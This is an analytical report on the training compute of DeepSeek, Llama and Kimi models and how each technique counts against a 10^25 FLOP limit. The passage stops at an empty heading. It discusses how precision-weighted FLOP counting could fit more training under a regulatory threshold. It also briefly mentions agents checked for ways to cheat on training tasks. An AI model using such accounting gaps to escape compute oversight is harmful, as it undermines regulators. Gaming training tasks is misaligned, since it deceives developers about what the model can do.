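A saving of about fivefold in training compute is the most reasonable estimate. Two independent formulas give nearly that figure, one of them without assuming that the advantage grows with scale. Because savings multiply, a fivefold saving accounts for about two-thirds of an elevenfold gap on a logarithmic scale, leaving a factor of a little over two for everything else. The estimate is very uncertain, and the experiments are compatible with any saving from less than threefold to the full elevenfold.

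This estimate applies to text prediction, and the gap in mathematics may have other causes. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B, a dense model, on 18 trillion tokens, using about 7.8×10^24 FLOP, a fifth of Llama's total. The model predicts the Pile much worse than Llama does, at 0.638 bits per byte, yet it beats Llama by more than five points on both MMLU-Pro and MATH. Neither sparsity nor extra compute can explain those higher scores, so something else must, most likely the training data.

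## What engineering reports show about cheaper and fewer operations

Sparsity explains all but a factor of about two of the compute gap between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the engineering behind V3 doesn't explain the rest, because it made each operation cheaper or faster, which cuts the cost and length of a training run but not the number of operations. Only methods that reach the same ability with fewer operations help a developer stay under a limit measured in FLOP, and DeepSeek adopted most of those after V3.

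### Eight-bit arithmetic

Developers usually train language models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplication in an 8-bit format that has one bit for the sign, four for the power of two and three for the digits. Three bits allow only eight steps between one power of two and the next, so rounding can change a number by up to about 6 per cent. But the chip can in theory multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and it has half as much data to store and move.

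The format also covers a narrow range of sizes. Engineers usually scale a whole table of numbers so that the largest one fits, but a single extreme value then pushes the ordinary ones towards zero. DeepSeek instead used a separate scale for every 128 numbers in a token's representation and for every 128-by-128 block of weights. It also found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits when it adds up products of 8-bit numbers. In a trial with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of nearly 2 per cent, so DeepSeek moved the running total to 32-bit storage after every 128 products. It kept attention, the router and the master copy of the weights in higher precision.

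To test 8-bit training, DeepSeek trained two smaller models, similar in size to V2 and V2-Lite, on about a trillion tokens each. Their loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss with 16-bit arithmetic. Training in 8-bit took as many operations as in 16-bit and gave a very slightly worse model, but each operation took less time.

### DualPipe and custom kernels

DeepSeek divided V3's 61 layers into 16 stages on different chips. Pieces of each batch pass through the stages in order, so the later stages are idle until the first piece arrives. Sending tokens to experts on other machines adds further delay, because it takes about as long as the arithmetic.

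DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe, feeds pieces of each batch in from both ends of a line of chips. Midway through a batch, a chip has a forward pass from one direction and a backward pass from the other, and it calculates for one while data for the other is in transit. DeepSeek gives formulas for the time each chip spends idle under DualPipe and two older schedules.

| Schedule | Idle time per batch | Example with 16 stages |
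|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | (p − 1)(F + B) | 45 |
| ZB1P | (p − 1)(F + B − 2W) | 15 |
| DualPipe | (p/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W) | 14 |

Here p is the number of stages, F and B are the times for one piece's forward and backward passes, W is the part of B spent calculating how the weights should change, and F&B is the time for an overlapped pair. The example ignores communication and sets F = 1, B = 2, W = 1 and F&B = 3. The 1:2 ratio of F to B matches the 2 forward and 4 backward FLOP in the 6ND rule.

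DualPipe's main benefit is that it overlaps communication with computation, since on arithmetic alone it is barely better than ZB1P. If DeepSeek had done the two in turn, pre-training could have taken up to twice as long, or about 5.3 million chip-hours, for the same 3.3×10^24 FLOP. However, DualPipe needs memory for two copies of the parameters.

DeepSeek also wrote its own kernels, the small programs that run on the chip. Links between machines carry 50 gigabytes per second and links inside a machine carry 160, so the kernels send a token to each machine only once, then pass it on to the chips there that need it. They occupy 20 of the H800's 132 processing units, leaving about 15 per cent of each chip unavailable for the model's arithmetic.

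For V4, DeepSeek merged communication between chips and arithmetic into one kernel. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this makes a finished model run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in general use, and up to 1.96 times as fast for tasks such as generating answers for reinforcement learning. Wider experts also make communication easier to hide behind arithmetic. An expert with d internal units does 6hd operations on a token of h numbers while the chips exchange 3h bytes, or 2d operations per byte. V4-Pro's experts have 3,072 internal units and V3's have 2,048, so V4-Pro does 1.5 times as much arithmetic per byte.

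Some of this engineering adds operations. To save memory, DeepSeek recalculated some intermediate results during V3's backward pass instead of storing them, and the 6ND estimate excludes this repeated work.

### What the $5.6 million covers

Dividing V3's compute of 3.3×10^24 FLOP by its 2.664 million pre-training chip-hours gives an average speed of about 340 trillion FLOP per second per chip. Zhao and colleagues' figure of 385 trillion is higher because it includes attention. The 340 trillion figure is about 35 per cent of the H800's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. A well-organised 16-bit run could in principle have been as fast, so the speed alone doesn't show how much DeepSeek gained from 8-bit arithmetic.

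DeepSeek got its widely quoted figure of $5.576 million by multiplying the chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Pre-training accounts for $5.328 million of this, training on longer texts for $238,000 and post-training for $10,000. The figure estimates the cost of renting the chips for the final run, and excludes earlier research and trial runs, the purchase price of the 2,048 chips, and staff costs.

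At the same speed and price, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $16 million and take 2,048 chips five and a half months. Faster chips or better scheduling could halve the cost and time, but the run would still use 10^25 FLOP.

### Multi-token prediction

Multi-token prediction was the main addition to V3's training that might have reduced the operations it needed. DeepSeek added a module, about as large as one layer, that takes the main model's internal representation and the next token, and predicts the token after that. The module's error was added to the normal training error with a weight of 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 after that. DeepSeek suggests that the extra prediction gives the model more to learn from each token and may encourage it to plan ahead.

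DeepSeek tested this at two sizes, training each model with and without the module on the same data. The small model had 15.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the large one had 228.7 billion parameters and was trained on 540 billion tokens.

| Test | Small, without | Small, with | Large, without | Large, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.658 | 0.657 |
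| MMLU | 50.0 | 53.3 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 25.4 | 31.4 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| MATH | 10.7 | 12.6 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| HumanEval, short programs | 20.7 | 26.8 | 44.5 | 53.7 |

Multi-token prediction raised scores on the nine tests other than the Pile by an average of 2.6 points for the small model and 1.8 for the large one. More than half of the large model's gain came from HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, so its 9.2-point rise is about 15 more correct programs. Plain text prediction didn't improve, so the method saved nothing on the usual measure, which is the compute needed to reach a given loss. The module itself added between one and two per cent to the compute.

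DeepSeek kept the method for V4 but left it out of V4.1-Flash's main pre-training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a separate module, trained afterwards to speed up text generation.

These results narrow down the cause of the remaining twofold compute gap between V3 and Llama at nearly equal text prediction. V3 used a standard optimiser and standard residual connections, and it compared each token with every earlier one. Its only new training objective, multi-token prediction, had no effect on text prediction. Either sparsity cut V3's compute more than fivefold, or the remaining gap comes from data and ordinary choices such as learning rates.

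### The Muon optimiser

The optimiser is the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the parameters. V3's optimiser, AdamW, sets the size of each parameter's change from that parameter's recent history. Muon, which Moonshot used for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek for V4, computes the changes for each weight matrix as a whole.

A proposed change to a matrix is usually strong in a few directions and weak in many others. Muon makes it about equally strong in all of them, so the model also learns from the weak ones. Calculating this exactly would be slow, so DeepSeek repeats a short formula ten times:

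M ← aM + b(MMᵀ)M + c(MMᵀ)²M

Each step replaces every strength s with as + bs³ + cs⁵. The first eight steps use a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315, which bring a direction with a strength of 0.01 close to 1 in four steps. The last two steps use a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5, which settle every strength at 1.

AdamW's arithmetic is negligible, but Muon's is noticeable in a very sparse model because Muon processes every expert, including those a given token doesn't use. With V4-Pro's published dimensions, Muon's ten steps take about 150,000 FLOP per parameter, or 2.3×10^17 FLOP for all the experts. Each update follows a batch of up to 94.4 million tokens, which takes 2.8×10^19 FLOP by the 6ND estimate. Muon therefore adds about 0.8 per cent, or 8×10^22 FLOP over the whole run. That is more than a quarter of the 3×10^23 FLOP between V4-Pro's 6ND estimate and the 10^25 line.

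Moonshot and DeepSeek evidently consider that a good trade. *Kimi K2* credits Muon with "advanced token efficiency", meaning a model learns more from each token, and *DeepSeek-V4* credits it with faster convergence. But DeepSeek doesn't compare Muon with AdamW when explaining its choice, so the V4 models don't show how much compute Muon saves. A fair test would tune both optimisers separately and compare them at several model sizes, in case the advantage shrinks as models grow.

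Unstable training can also waste operations. If the loss suddenly jumps, the developer may have to return to an earlier copy of the model and repeat part of the run. Moonshot added a correction to Muon that limits extreme values in attention, and reports that K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. When V4's loss spiked, DeepSeek went back a short way and then, for a time, chose experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters. This requires an extra forward pass, which adds 2 FLOP per active parameter to the usual 6. DeepSeek calls the overall overhead negligible, but if it had used the method for 10 per cent of V4-Pro's training, the extra operations would have taken the run over 10^25 FLOP.

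### Sparse attention

V3 compares each token with every earlier one, while V4 makes fewer comparisons by using two methods in alternate layers. The first merges every four tokens into a single entry, and a small scoring network, the indexer, selects which entries to use for each token, up to 1,024 in V4-Pro. The second merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries. Both methods also include the latest 128 tokens individually.

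The published dimensions allow a rough estimate for each model. In training, each comparison takes about 82,000 FLOP per layer on the forward pass in V3 and about 262,000 in V4-Pro, because V4-Pro compares longer lists of numbers. But V4-Pro makes far fewer comparisons. The table's figures include a backward pass, counted as twice the forward pass, and are averages over all positions in a text. For V3 at about 4,000 tokens, the result is 31 billion FLOP, close to the 28 billion implied by Zhao and colleagues' figures.

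| Length of text (tokens) | Attention per training token, V3's design (billion FLOP) | Attention per training token, V4-Pro's design (billion FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 31 | 19 |
| 65,536 | 490 | 48 |
| 1,048,576 | 7,900 | 320 |

Sparse attention saves little compute on short texts and a great deal on long ones. Attention took about 11 per cent of V3's pre-training compute, so removing it completely would have saved no more than that. If V3's design were trained on million-token texts, attention would take about 35 times as much compute as the active parameters. Sparse attention mainly makes long texts practical, so it can't be the reason a model trained on short texts needs little compute.

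DeepSeek didn't isolate how sparse attention affected V4's quality. It first trained V4-Flash with dense attention for a trillion tokens, then switched to sparse attention when it lengthened the training texts to 64,000 tokens. It dropped the dense stage for V4.1-Flash, which suggests it had become more confident in sparse attention.

### Changed residual connections

A standard model uses residual connections, in which each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers and the next layer takes the total as input. V4 keeps four such lists. Each layer takes a mixture of the four as input and adds its output back to them in different proportions, while the lists also mix with one another.

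An earlier version of this design, Hyper-Connections, often made training unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers, because repeated mixing could amplify the numbers. DeepSeek's version requires the weights that mix the four lists to be non-negative and to sum to 1 in every row and column. Mixing can then redistribute the numbers but can't increase their overall size, however many layers there are.

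DeepSeek measured that the change makes a pipeline stage take 6.7 per cent longer, even after optimisation. Most of the delay comes from moving data. Based on the published dimensions, the change adds less than 0.2 per cent to the parameter arithmetic. DeepSeek says the new connections strengthen the model but gives no measured gain for them in V4.

In DeepSeek's comparison of finished base models, V4-Flash beats V3.2 on 17 of 24 tests after training with about a quarter less compute than V3. It scores lower on MATH (57.4 against 60.5) and on the programming test BigCodeBench (56.8 against 63.9). DeepSeek attributes the result to architecture, data quality and training methods together. V4-Flash was also trained on more than twice as many tokens as V3. The comparison tests all these changes at once, so it can't show what any single one contributed.

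### Moonshot's claim for Kimi K3

Kimi claims in its launch post and in the abstract of its technical report that K3 improves "overall scaling efficiency" by about 2.5 times over K2. If the gain holds at full scale, K3's recipe could reach K2's level with about 1.2×10^24 FLOP instead of 3.0×10^24, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would match a run of 2.5×10^25 FLOP with K2's recipe.

Moonshot credits a combination of changes. K3's attention carries a fixed-size summary forward in most layers. Its residual connections let each layer draw selectively on earlier layers instead of adding them all equally. Moonshot also redesigned the experts and improved the training and data recipes.

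Greater sparsity can explain very little of the gain. K3 uses 16 of 896 experts, a sparsity of 56, compared with K2's 48. When Moonshot designed K2, it measured a gain of about 1.2 times for each doubling of sparsity. At that rate, the increase from 48 to 56 gives a gain of 4 per cent, and the other changes together would have to account for a gain of about 2.4 times.

The launch post has no loss curves, and it doesn't give the size of the models compared or the text used to test them. The 2.5 figure includes the effect of the data recipe, so it doesn't measure engineering alone, and it would be too high if the test text resembled the new training data. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* reports that K3 has the same pattern of layers as Moonshot's earlier Kimi-Linear-48B, with 58 times the total parameters. This shows that Moonshot had tried the attention design at a smaller scale before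 it built K3, but it doesn't show how much compute the design saves.

### How to count low-precision operations

In a chart of the computation needed to generate each token, DeepSeek's 2026 paper *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* counts a 16-bit operation as one operation, an 8-bit operation as half and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. These weights roughly reflect the work a chip has to do. The European Commission and the 6ND formula count all operations equally, whatever their precision.

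The difference is larger than any correction to V4-Pro's total. The table below applies both methods to V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens, with attention always in 16-bit. The 8-bit row assumes that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro mostly in 8-bit, as it did V3. The 4-bit row is hypothetical.

| Method of counting V4-Pro | Parameters only (10^24 FLOP) | With attention, 4,096-token texts (10^24 FLOP) | With attention, 65,536-token texts (10^24 FLOP) |
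|---|---|---|---|
| Every operation counts as 1 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 11.3 |
| Weighted, parameter arithmetic in 8-bit | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Weighted, parameter arithmetic in 4-bit | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

By a simple count, including attention puts V4-Pro's pre-training above 10^25 FLOP at either sequence length. However, DeepSeek packed several documents into each training sequence and stopped tokens from attending across documents, so attention compute depends on document length instead. The total passes 10^25 FLOP if the average token came from a document of more than about 1,100 tokens, which is very likely because DeepSeek prioritized scientific papers and other long documents. Pre-training alone therefore probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

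On a count weighted by precision, the same run is far below 10^25 FLOP. A weighted limit of 10^25 would allow 2×10^25 operations in 8-bit or 4×10^25 in 4-bit. Llama 3.1 405B's 3.8×10^25 FLOP would count as 9.5×10^24, just under the limit, if Meta could have done all of them in 4-bit.

Whether a weighted count makes sense depends on how much a model learns from a low-precision operation. DeepSeek's tests suggest that 8-bit operations are nearly as useful as 16-bit ones, so halving their weight would badly understate their contribution. The evidence for 4-bit is less favourable. In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) trained a 430-million-parameter model on 12.8 billion tokens with several 4-bit recipes. The best recipe with 4-bit arithmetic in both passes raised the loss by 1.07 per cent. Using 4-bit only in the backward pass raised the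 loss by 0.32 to 0.72 per cent, and using it only in the forward pass raised it by 0.94 to 1.22 per cent.

Further training may not remove that penalty. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single weight and must round it to a whole number before using it. The ideal value is ¼. When the weight rounds to 0, it is too low, so training raises it until it rounds to 1. That is too high, so training lowers it again. The weight rounds to 1 in a quarter of the steps, and the average error is three times what it would be if the weight always rounded to 0.

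Kim and colleagues' formula includes a lasting penalty of this kind and predicts that the best precision rises with the compute budget. If so, 4-bit training would be least attractive for the largest runs. But their largest experiments used about 2×10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/50,000 of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so the prediction is uncertain for runs near that threshold.

A weighted count would also depend on the hardware. Multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one, as V4's experts do, is no faster on existing chips than multiplying two 8-bit numbers. *DeepSeek-V4* says that future chips could in theory do it a third more efficiently, and the same calculation would then need a different weight. A plain count avoids this problem and gives developers no reason to lower precision to fit more training under a limit. It may slightly favour 16-bit precision, since a developer at the limit with money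 to spare would get a little more from each 16-bit operation.

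## What is known about the training data

Sparsity and engineering explain only part of the compute gap between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Training data is the most likely cause of the rest, and of V3's large lead in mathematics. Developers describe their training data less than any other part of their work. They publish token counts and a few categories of text, but rarely publish tests that compare one dataset with another.

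### Three ways to spend 10^25 FLOP

Since the 6ND rule multiplies active parameters by tokens, a developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 looked for the best balance by training more than 400 dense models. It fitted their loss with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term falls as the number of parameters N rises, and the third falls as the number of tokens D rises. Because the two exponents are close, the best N and D grow at about the same rate as compute increases. The best ratio is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI corrected the fitted values to E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The table applies these values to three ways of splitting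 10^25 FLOP between parameters and tokens.

| Active parameters (billion) | Tokens (trillion) | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss | FLOP to write one token (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 289 | 5.8 | 20 | 1.912 | 578 |
| 100 | 16.7 | 167 | 1.920 | 200 |
| 30 | 55.6 | 1,850 | 1.946 | 60 |

At this scale, even the small differences between these losses represent a lot of compute. A well-balanced run would reach the loss in the second row with 6.3×10^24 FLOP and the loss in the third with 1.7×10^24. By this measure, a developer who chose the smallest model would waste more than four-fifths of the compute budget. The formula comes from much smaller dense models, so these figures are only rough estimates.

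Developers accept some of this waste because they also have to pay to run the model. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, the largest model in the table would use another 10^25 FLOP to generate 17 trillion tokens. The smallest could generate 167 trillion with the same compute. This difference matters more for models that reason at length, and generating practice answers for reinforcement learning takes the same compute per token.

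A mixture-of-experts model also loses less from having few active parameters, since it can hold many more in idle experts. Tian and colleagues found that such a model does best with about 60 per cent more tokens than a dense one for the same compute. That implies about 2.6 times as many tokens per active parameter, or roughly 50 if the dense figure is 20. Developers use far more, a practice usually called overtraining. V3 had 400 tokens per active parameter, Kimi K2 had 484, V4-Pro had 673 and V4.1-Flash had about 2,800. Llama 3.1 405B, with 39, was much closer to the dense optimum.

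Overtraining requires a lot of text, and good text is limited. In *Kimi K2*, Moonshot gives this as its reason for trying to get more learning out of each token. A developer can do that by choosing better text or rewriting the good text it already has.

### Experiments with filtering and rewriting

The best-known controlled experiment on filtering is DataComp-LM, an academic project from 2024. Participants started from the same pool of web pages and used the same training recipes, so only the choice of text differed. The most successful filter was a small classifier that selected text resembling good answers to questions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion of the filtered tokens scored 64 per cent on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B, trained with 6.6 times as much compute, scored 66 per cent.

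The filter probably didn't save that much by itself. Meta had trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, so much of its compute improved the model little. By the Chinchilla formula, Llama's advantage in size and tokens was equivalent to about 2.5 times the compute in well-balanced runs. A 2.5-fold saving would still cover the gap of slightly more than twofold between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B that sparsity doesn't explain. But that gap is for text prediction, and a filter that favours question-and-answer text may help more with exams. GPT-4 had written many of the classifier's examples of good text, so the filter depended on a stronger model.

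Moonshot tested rewriting in 2025 while developing Kimi K2. It further trained an early version of the model on encyclopaedia text in three ways, then measured its accuracy on SimpleQA.

| Text used | Passes through the text | SimpleQA accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76 |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.39 |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.94 |

Rewriting the text once gave 70 per cent of the total gain. Using ten versions added a further 1.55 points, about 67 questions on a test of some 4,300, and part of that could be chance. The experiment suggests that a model recalls a fact better after training on it in different words. It is weaker evidence about general ability, because SimpleQA tests the kind of fact that an encyclopaedia contains. Moonshot also didn't compare rewritten text with the same amount of new text, which would be the natural alternative for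 a developer that could find some.

To rewrite a long document, Moonshot split it into short passages and had a language model rephrase each one in a chosen style, with the earlier passages as context. It then joined the results and checked that the meaning matched the original. It turned mathematical documents into something like study notes and translated others into English. In the full training run, it rewrote each large collection at most twice. Moonshot still regards factual errors and scaling to large datasets as open problems.

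Rewriting data also takes compute, because generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on it. If Moonshot's rewriter was as large as K2, each rewritten token took at least a third more compute than an ordinary one. The European Commission would count the extra compute unless the data was public.

DeepSeek is more wary of machine-written text. For V4.1-Flash, it removed model outputs that added little information, including those of weaker models, along with poor machine translations. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes such text as "implicit duplication" that may do harm over a long training run. This doesn't necessarily contradict Moonshot's result, which came from a short test with checked rewrites. DeepSeek also doesn't say whether it kept text written by stronger models.

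### What developers disclose and withhold

| Model | Tokens (trillion) | What the developer discloses about the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 | Four domains: web text, code, mathematics and knowledge |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 32 to 33 | Mathematics, code, web pages and long documents; a larger multilingual collection than V3's; records of agents at work in a later stage |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45 | Seven text-only tokens for every multimodal one; more recent code; broad types of image data |

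The accounts of these datasets give no percentages for code, mathematics, individual languages or machine-written text. The most precise figure in the table, apart from the totals, is the 7:1 ratio for V4.1-Flash, which implies about 39.4 trillion text-only tokens and 5.6 trillion tokens from documents that include images.

DeepSeek's total of 45 trillion tokens presumably includes repeats, because its documents had "epoch counts", the number of times the model sees each document. When DeepSeek had both a text-only and an illustrated version of a document, it kept the illustrated one and used the larger of the two counts. Repeats don't change the training compute, because a repeated token takes as many operations as a new one, but DeepSeek may have collected far fewer than 45 trillion distinct tokens.

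The developers are more open about their methods. For V4, DeepSeek filtered out web pages mass-generated from templates because, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, training on such text can degrade a model. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek had more subject experts help define what counts as good text. It also stopped relying on small trials that judge samples one by one, and instead used a series of runs with more and more parameters and data to test how whole collections work together. The scores from those runs would be the best evidence of how much its data improved, but DeepSeek doesn't give them.

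### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash compared with V4-Pro

Without those scores, the best available comparison is between two of DeepSeek's base models. V4.1-Flash used about 45 per cent of V4-Pro's estimated pre-training compute and has about a third as many active parameters when generating text. DeepSeek still calls V4.1-Flash's performance "fully on par" with its predecessors' and partly credits better data.

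| Test | What it contains | V4-Flash-Base | V4-Pro-Base | V4.1-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic multiple-choice questions | 68.3 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 69.5 | 76.8 | 79.4 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 57.4 | 64.5 | 61.1 |
| MGSM | School mathematics in several languages | 85.7 | 84.4 | 80.2 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | Short factual questions | 30.1 | 55.2 | 42.3 |
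| LongBench-V2 | Questions about long documents | 44.7 | 51.5 | 45.2 |

V4.1-Flash scores lower than V4-Pro on 12 of the 16 text tests that DeepSeek lists and higher on four, and its average is 2.2 points lower, so "fully on par" is generous. It trails by 12.9 points on factual questions and by 6.3 on long documents. Without those two tests and MultiLoKo, a multilingual knowledge test, it trails by an average of less than one point. Its results are still striking for a model that used less than half the compute.

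Factual recall again seems to depend heavily on total parameters, since the three models' SimpleQA-Verified scores rise with size. But V3.2 scores only 28.3, less than either Flash model, even though it has more than twice as many parameters as V4-Flash. Something other than size must have improved after V3.2, and larger and better training data is an obvious candidate.

DeepSeek also tested how well the three base models predict text from its internal documents, private code and academic material. V4.1-Flash did best on all of it, and DeepSeek reports an improvement of 5 to 10 per cent. No developer outside DeepSeek could have trained on these exact tests. However, V4.1-Flash's training data included more recent code and newer software frameworks than V4-Pro's, which would help it predict recent internal documents even if its data was no better in general.

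The comparison can't isolate the effect of data because DeepSeek changed so much else. It added the encoder-decoder design and the lookup memory, and dropped multi-token prediction and the dense-attention stage. It also used a different form of sparse attention and a new update rule for the word tables, and trained the model on images from the start.

V4.1-Flash was also trained on 36 per cent more tokens than V4-Pro, but this probably explains little. By the Chinchilla formula, the extra tokens offset only about 6 per cent of the increase in loss from cutting active parameters from 49 billion to 16 billion. The formula ignores inactive parameters, but V4-Pro has more of those as well. The main candidates are therefore better text and better architecture, and nobody outside DeepSeek can tell how much each contributed. A clean test would be to train one small model on V4's data and an identical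 one on V4.1's.

Post-training data may have made a larger difference. The finished V4.1-Flash beats V4-Pro by 18 points on Terminal-Bench 3.0, although its base model is no stronger overall. DeepSeek says it used no new post-training algorithms, and attributes almost all of the improvement to synthetic tasks that are more numerous, more varied and easier to check. One agent picks a software project and designs a task, and another builds the environment and tests. Several others then attempt the task while an inspector looks for errors and ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixes any faults. But DeepSeek also scaled up reinforcement learning, and scores rose with the number of training steps, so some of the gain came from compute.

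### Distillation from a developer's own models

A developer can also get good training data from a stronger model. In the simplest form of distillation, the stronger model generates answers and the developer's model trains on them as ordinary text. DeepSeek did this for V3 with its reasoning model R1. R1's answers were accurate but long and badly formatted, so DeepSeek first trained an expert model in each field to check its work as R1 does but write more concisely. The expert models then generated answers, and DeepSeek kept the best ones. V3's whole fine-tuning set, including material from other sources, had 1.5 million examples.

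DeepSeek measured the benefit on V2.5, V3's predecessor. Training on the experts' answers raised its MATH-500 score from 74.6 to 83.2 and its LiveCodeBench score from 31.1 to 37.4. The average mathematics answer also grew from 769 to 1,510 tokens, so part of the improvement may have come from writing longer answers.

V3 beats Llama 3.1 405B on MATH-500 by 16.4 points. If distillation from R1 helped V3 as much as it helped V2.5, it accounts for about half of that lead. Distillation can't account for all of V3's strength in mathematics, because V3's base model was already 12.6 points ahead of Llama's on the related MATH test before DeepSeek fine-tuned it on R1's outputs.

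For V4, DeepSeek used a richer form of distillation to combine the skills of its specialists, of which there were more than ten. The student writes its own answer, and at every position a specialist gives a probability for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens that could come next. Training then reduces

loss = Σ w_i · KL(student ‖ teacher_i), where KL(s ‖ t) = Σ s(y) · ln(s(y)/t(y))

Here w_i is the weight given to each teacher and y runs over all possible next tokens. The measure is zero when the student and teacher give every token the same probability, and is large when the student gives a high probability to a token that has a low probability under the teacher. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the teacher gives them probabilities of 99 and 1 per cent. A student that gives each 50 per cent has a loss of 1.61, and one that gives them 90 and 10 per cent has a loss of 0.14.

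This comparison teaches more per token than a written answer because the student learns how good each alternative token was. Because the student writes the text, it also gets corrections for its own mistakes. DeepSeek found that comparing only the token the student chose made training noisy and often unstable, so it compared the whole vocabulary.

Because V4's specialists shared the student's base model, DeepSeek didn't need a larger teacher. For V4.1-Flash it used more than 40 teachers, some from different stages of development and possibly with different architectures. So a larger model such as V4-Pro could be among them, but DeepSeek doesn't identify the teachers.

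Meta's Llama 4 is a clearer case of dependence on a larger model. In April 2025, Meta released Scout and Maverick, each with 17 billion active parameters. It trained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion, which gives 4.1×10^24 and 2.2×10^24 FLOP, both well below 10^25. Meta credited much of their quality to distillation from Behemoth, a model with 288 billion active parameters that it announced but didn't release. Meta hasn't published a final compute total for Behemoth, but a model of that size passes 10^25 FLOP after 5.8 trillion tokens, far fewer than Scout or Maverick had. Behemoth therefore almost certainly exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and a cap at that level would have ruled it out.

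### The dispute over American models' outputs

American companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done so. In February 2026, according to the Russian outlet The Insider, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, including over 3.4 million by Moonshot. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about such attempts in April.

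The dispute became diplomatic after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, cited information held by the American government and said that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 on a large scale to develop K3. He accepted that legitimate distillation helps make smaller models, but called this case theft of American technology. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected that he had given no justification. They also argued that a model's output isn't under copyright, so using it isn't intellectual property theft.

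The Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. This is a good answer to the idea that K3 is simply a copy of Fable, because nobody could pre-train a model of that size in two weeks, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that Moonshot used Fable's outputs in post-training. V3's entire post-training would have taken less than three hours on DeepSeek's full cluster, although K3's post-training was far larger. Fable had also entered an independent index in June, so some people had access before 1 July. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models for much longer.

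Anthropic later made the more specific accusation that Moonshot had passed Kimi users' questions to Claude, presented the answers as Kimi's own and then used them for training, according to The Insider. In one case Anthropic counted nearly 300,000 questions, most of them answered by its Opus model. It said DeepSeek and Xiaomi had done similar things. China's commerce ministry had already said that claims of industrial-scale distillation had no factual or legal basis. If Anthropic is right, some users may have formed their opinion of Kimi from Claude's answers, but tests that run the downloaded weights would be unaffected.

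K3's training data probably contained text written by Claude. After the launch, people shared a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then analysed a larger set of K3's answers and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. These answers don't show how Moonshot obtained the text or how much K3 learned from it, since Claude's answers are also common on public websites.

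Judging by the size of the alleged campaigns, Claude's answers could have shaped much of a model's post-training, including how it reasons and uses tools, but they couldn't have replaced its pre-training. If each of the 3.4 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot produced 10,000 tokens, a generous assumption, the total would be 34 billion tokens, or about 0.2 per cent of the text Moonshot used to pre-train K2. But 3.4 million examples is more than twice the size of V3's whole fine-tuning set. Outsiders also usually see only a closed model's text, not the full probabilities that DeepSeek got from its own specialists.

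Some people outside Moonshot doubt that distillation is the main explanation for K3. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that its results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, credited a small and very talented team whose research on reinforcement learning, architecture and data made up for much of its lack of compute. Both men were giving first impressions soon after the launch, and neither had seen Moonshot's training data. But Bakker works for a competitor, so he had no obvious reason to flatter Moonshot.

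K3's weakness at writing exploits fits either view. If K3 was trained mainly on Claude's answers, it should do worst at tasks that Claude refuses, which include attacks on software. But GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro also do poorly on multi-step cyber tasks, and a shortage of compute or suitable practice tasks would produce the same weakness in a model trained without Claude's answers.

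## Compute spent outside the main training run

Besides the pre-training run that 6ND measures, a developer uses compute for post-training, for the experiments that precede the main run, and for every answer the finished model gives. DeepSeek used very little compute to post-train V3, but a year later its post-training compute was more than a tenth of its pre-training compute. The research behind V3 probably took more compute than training the model did.

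### What reinforcement learning costs

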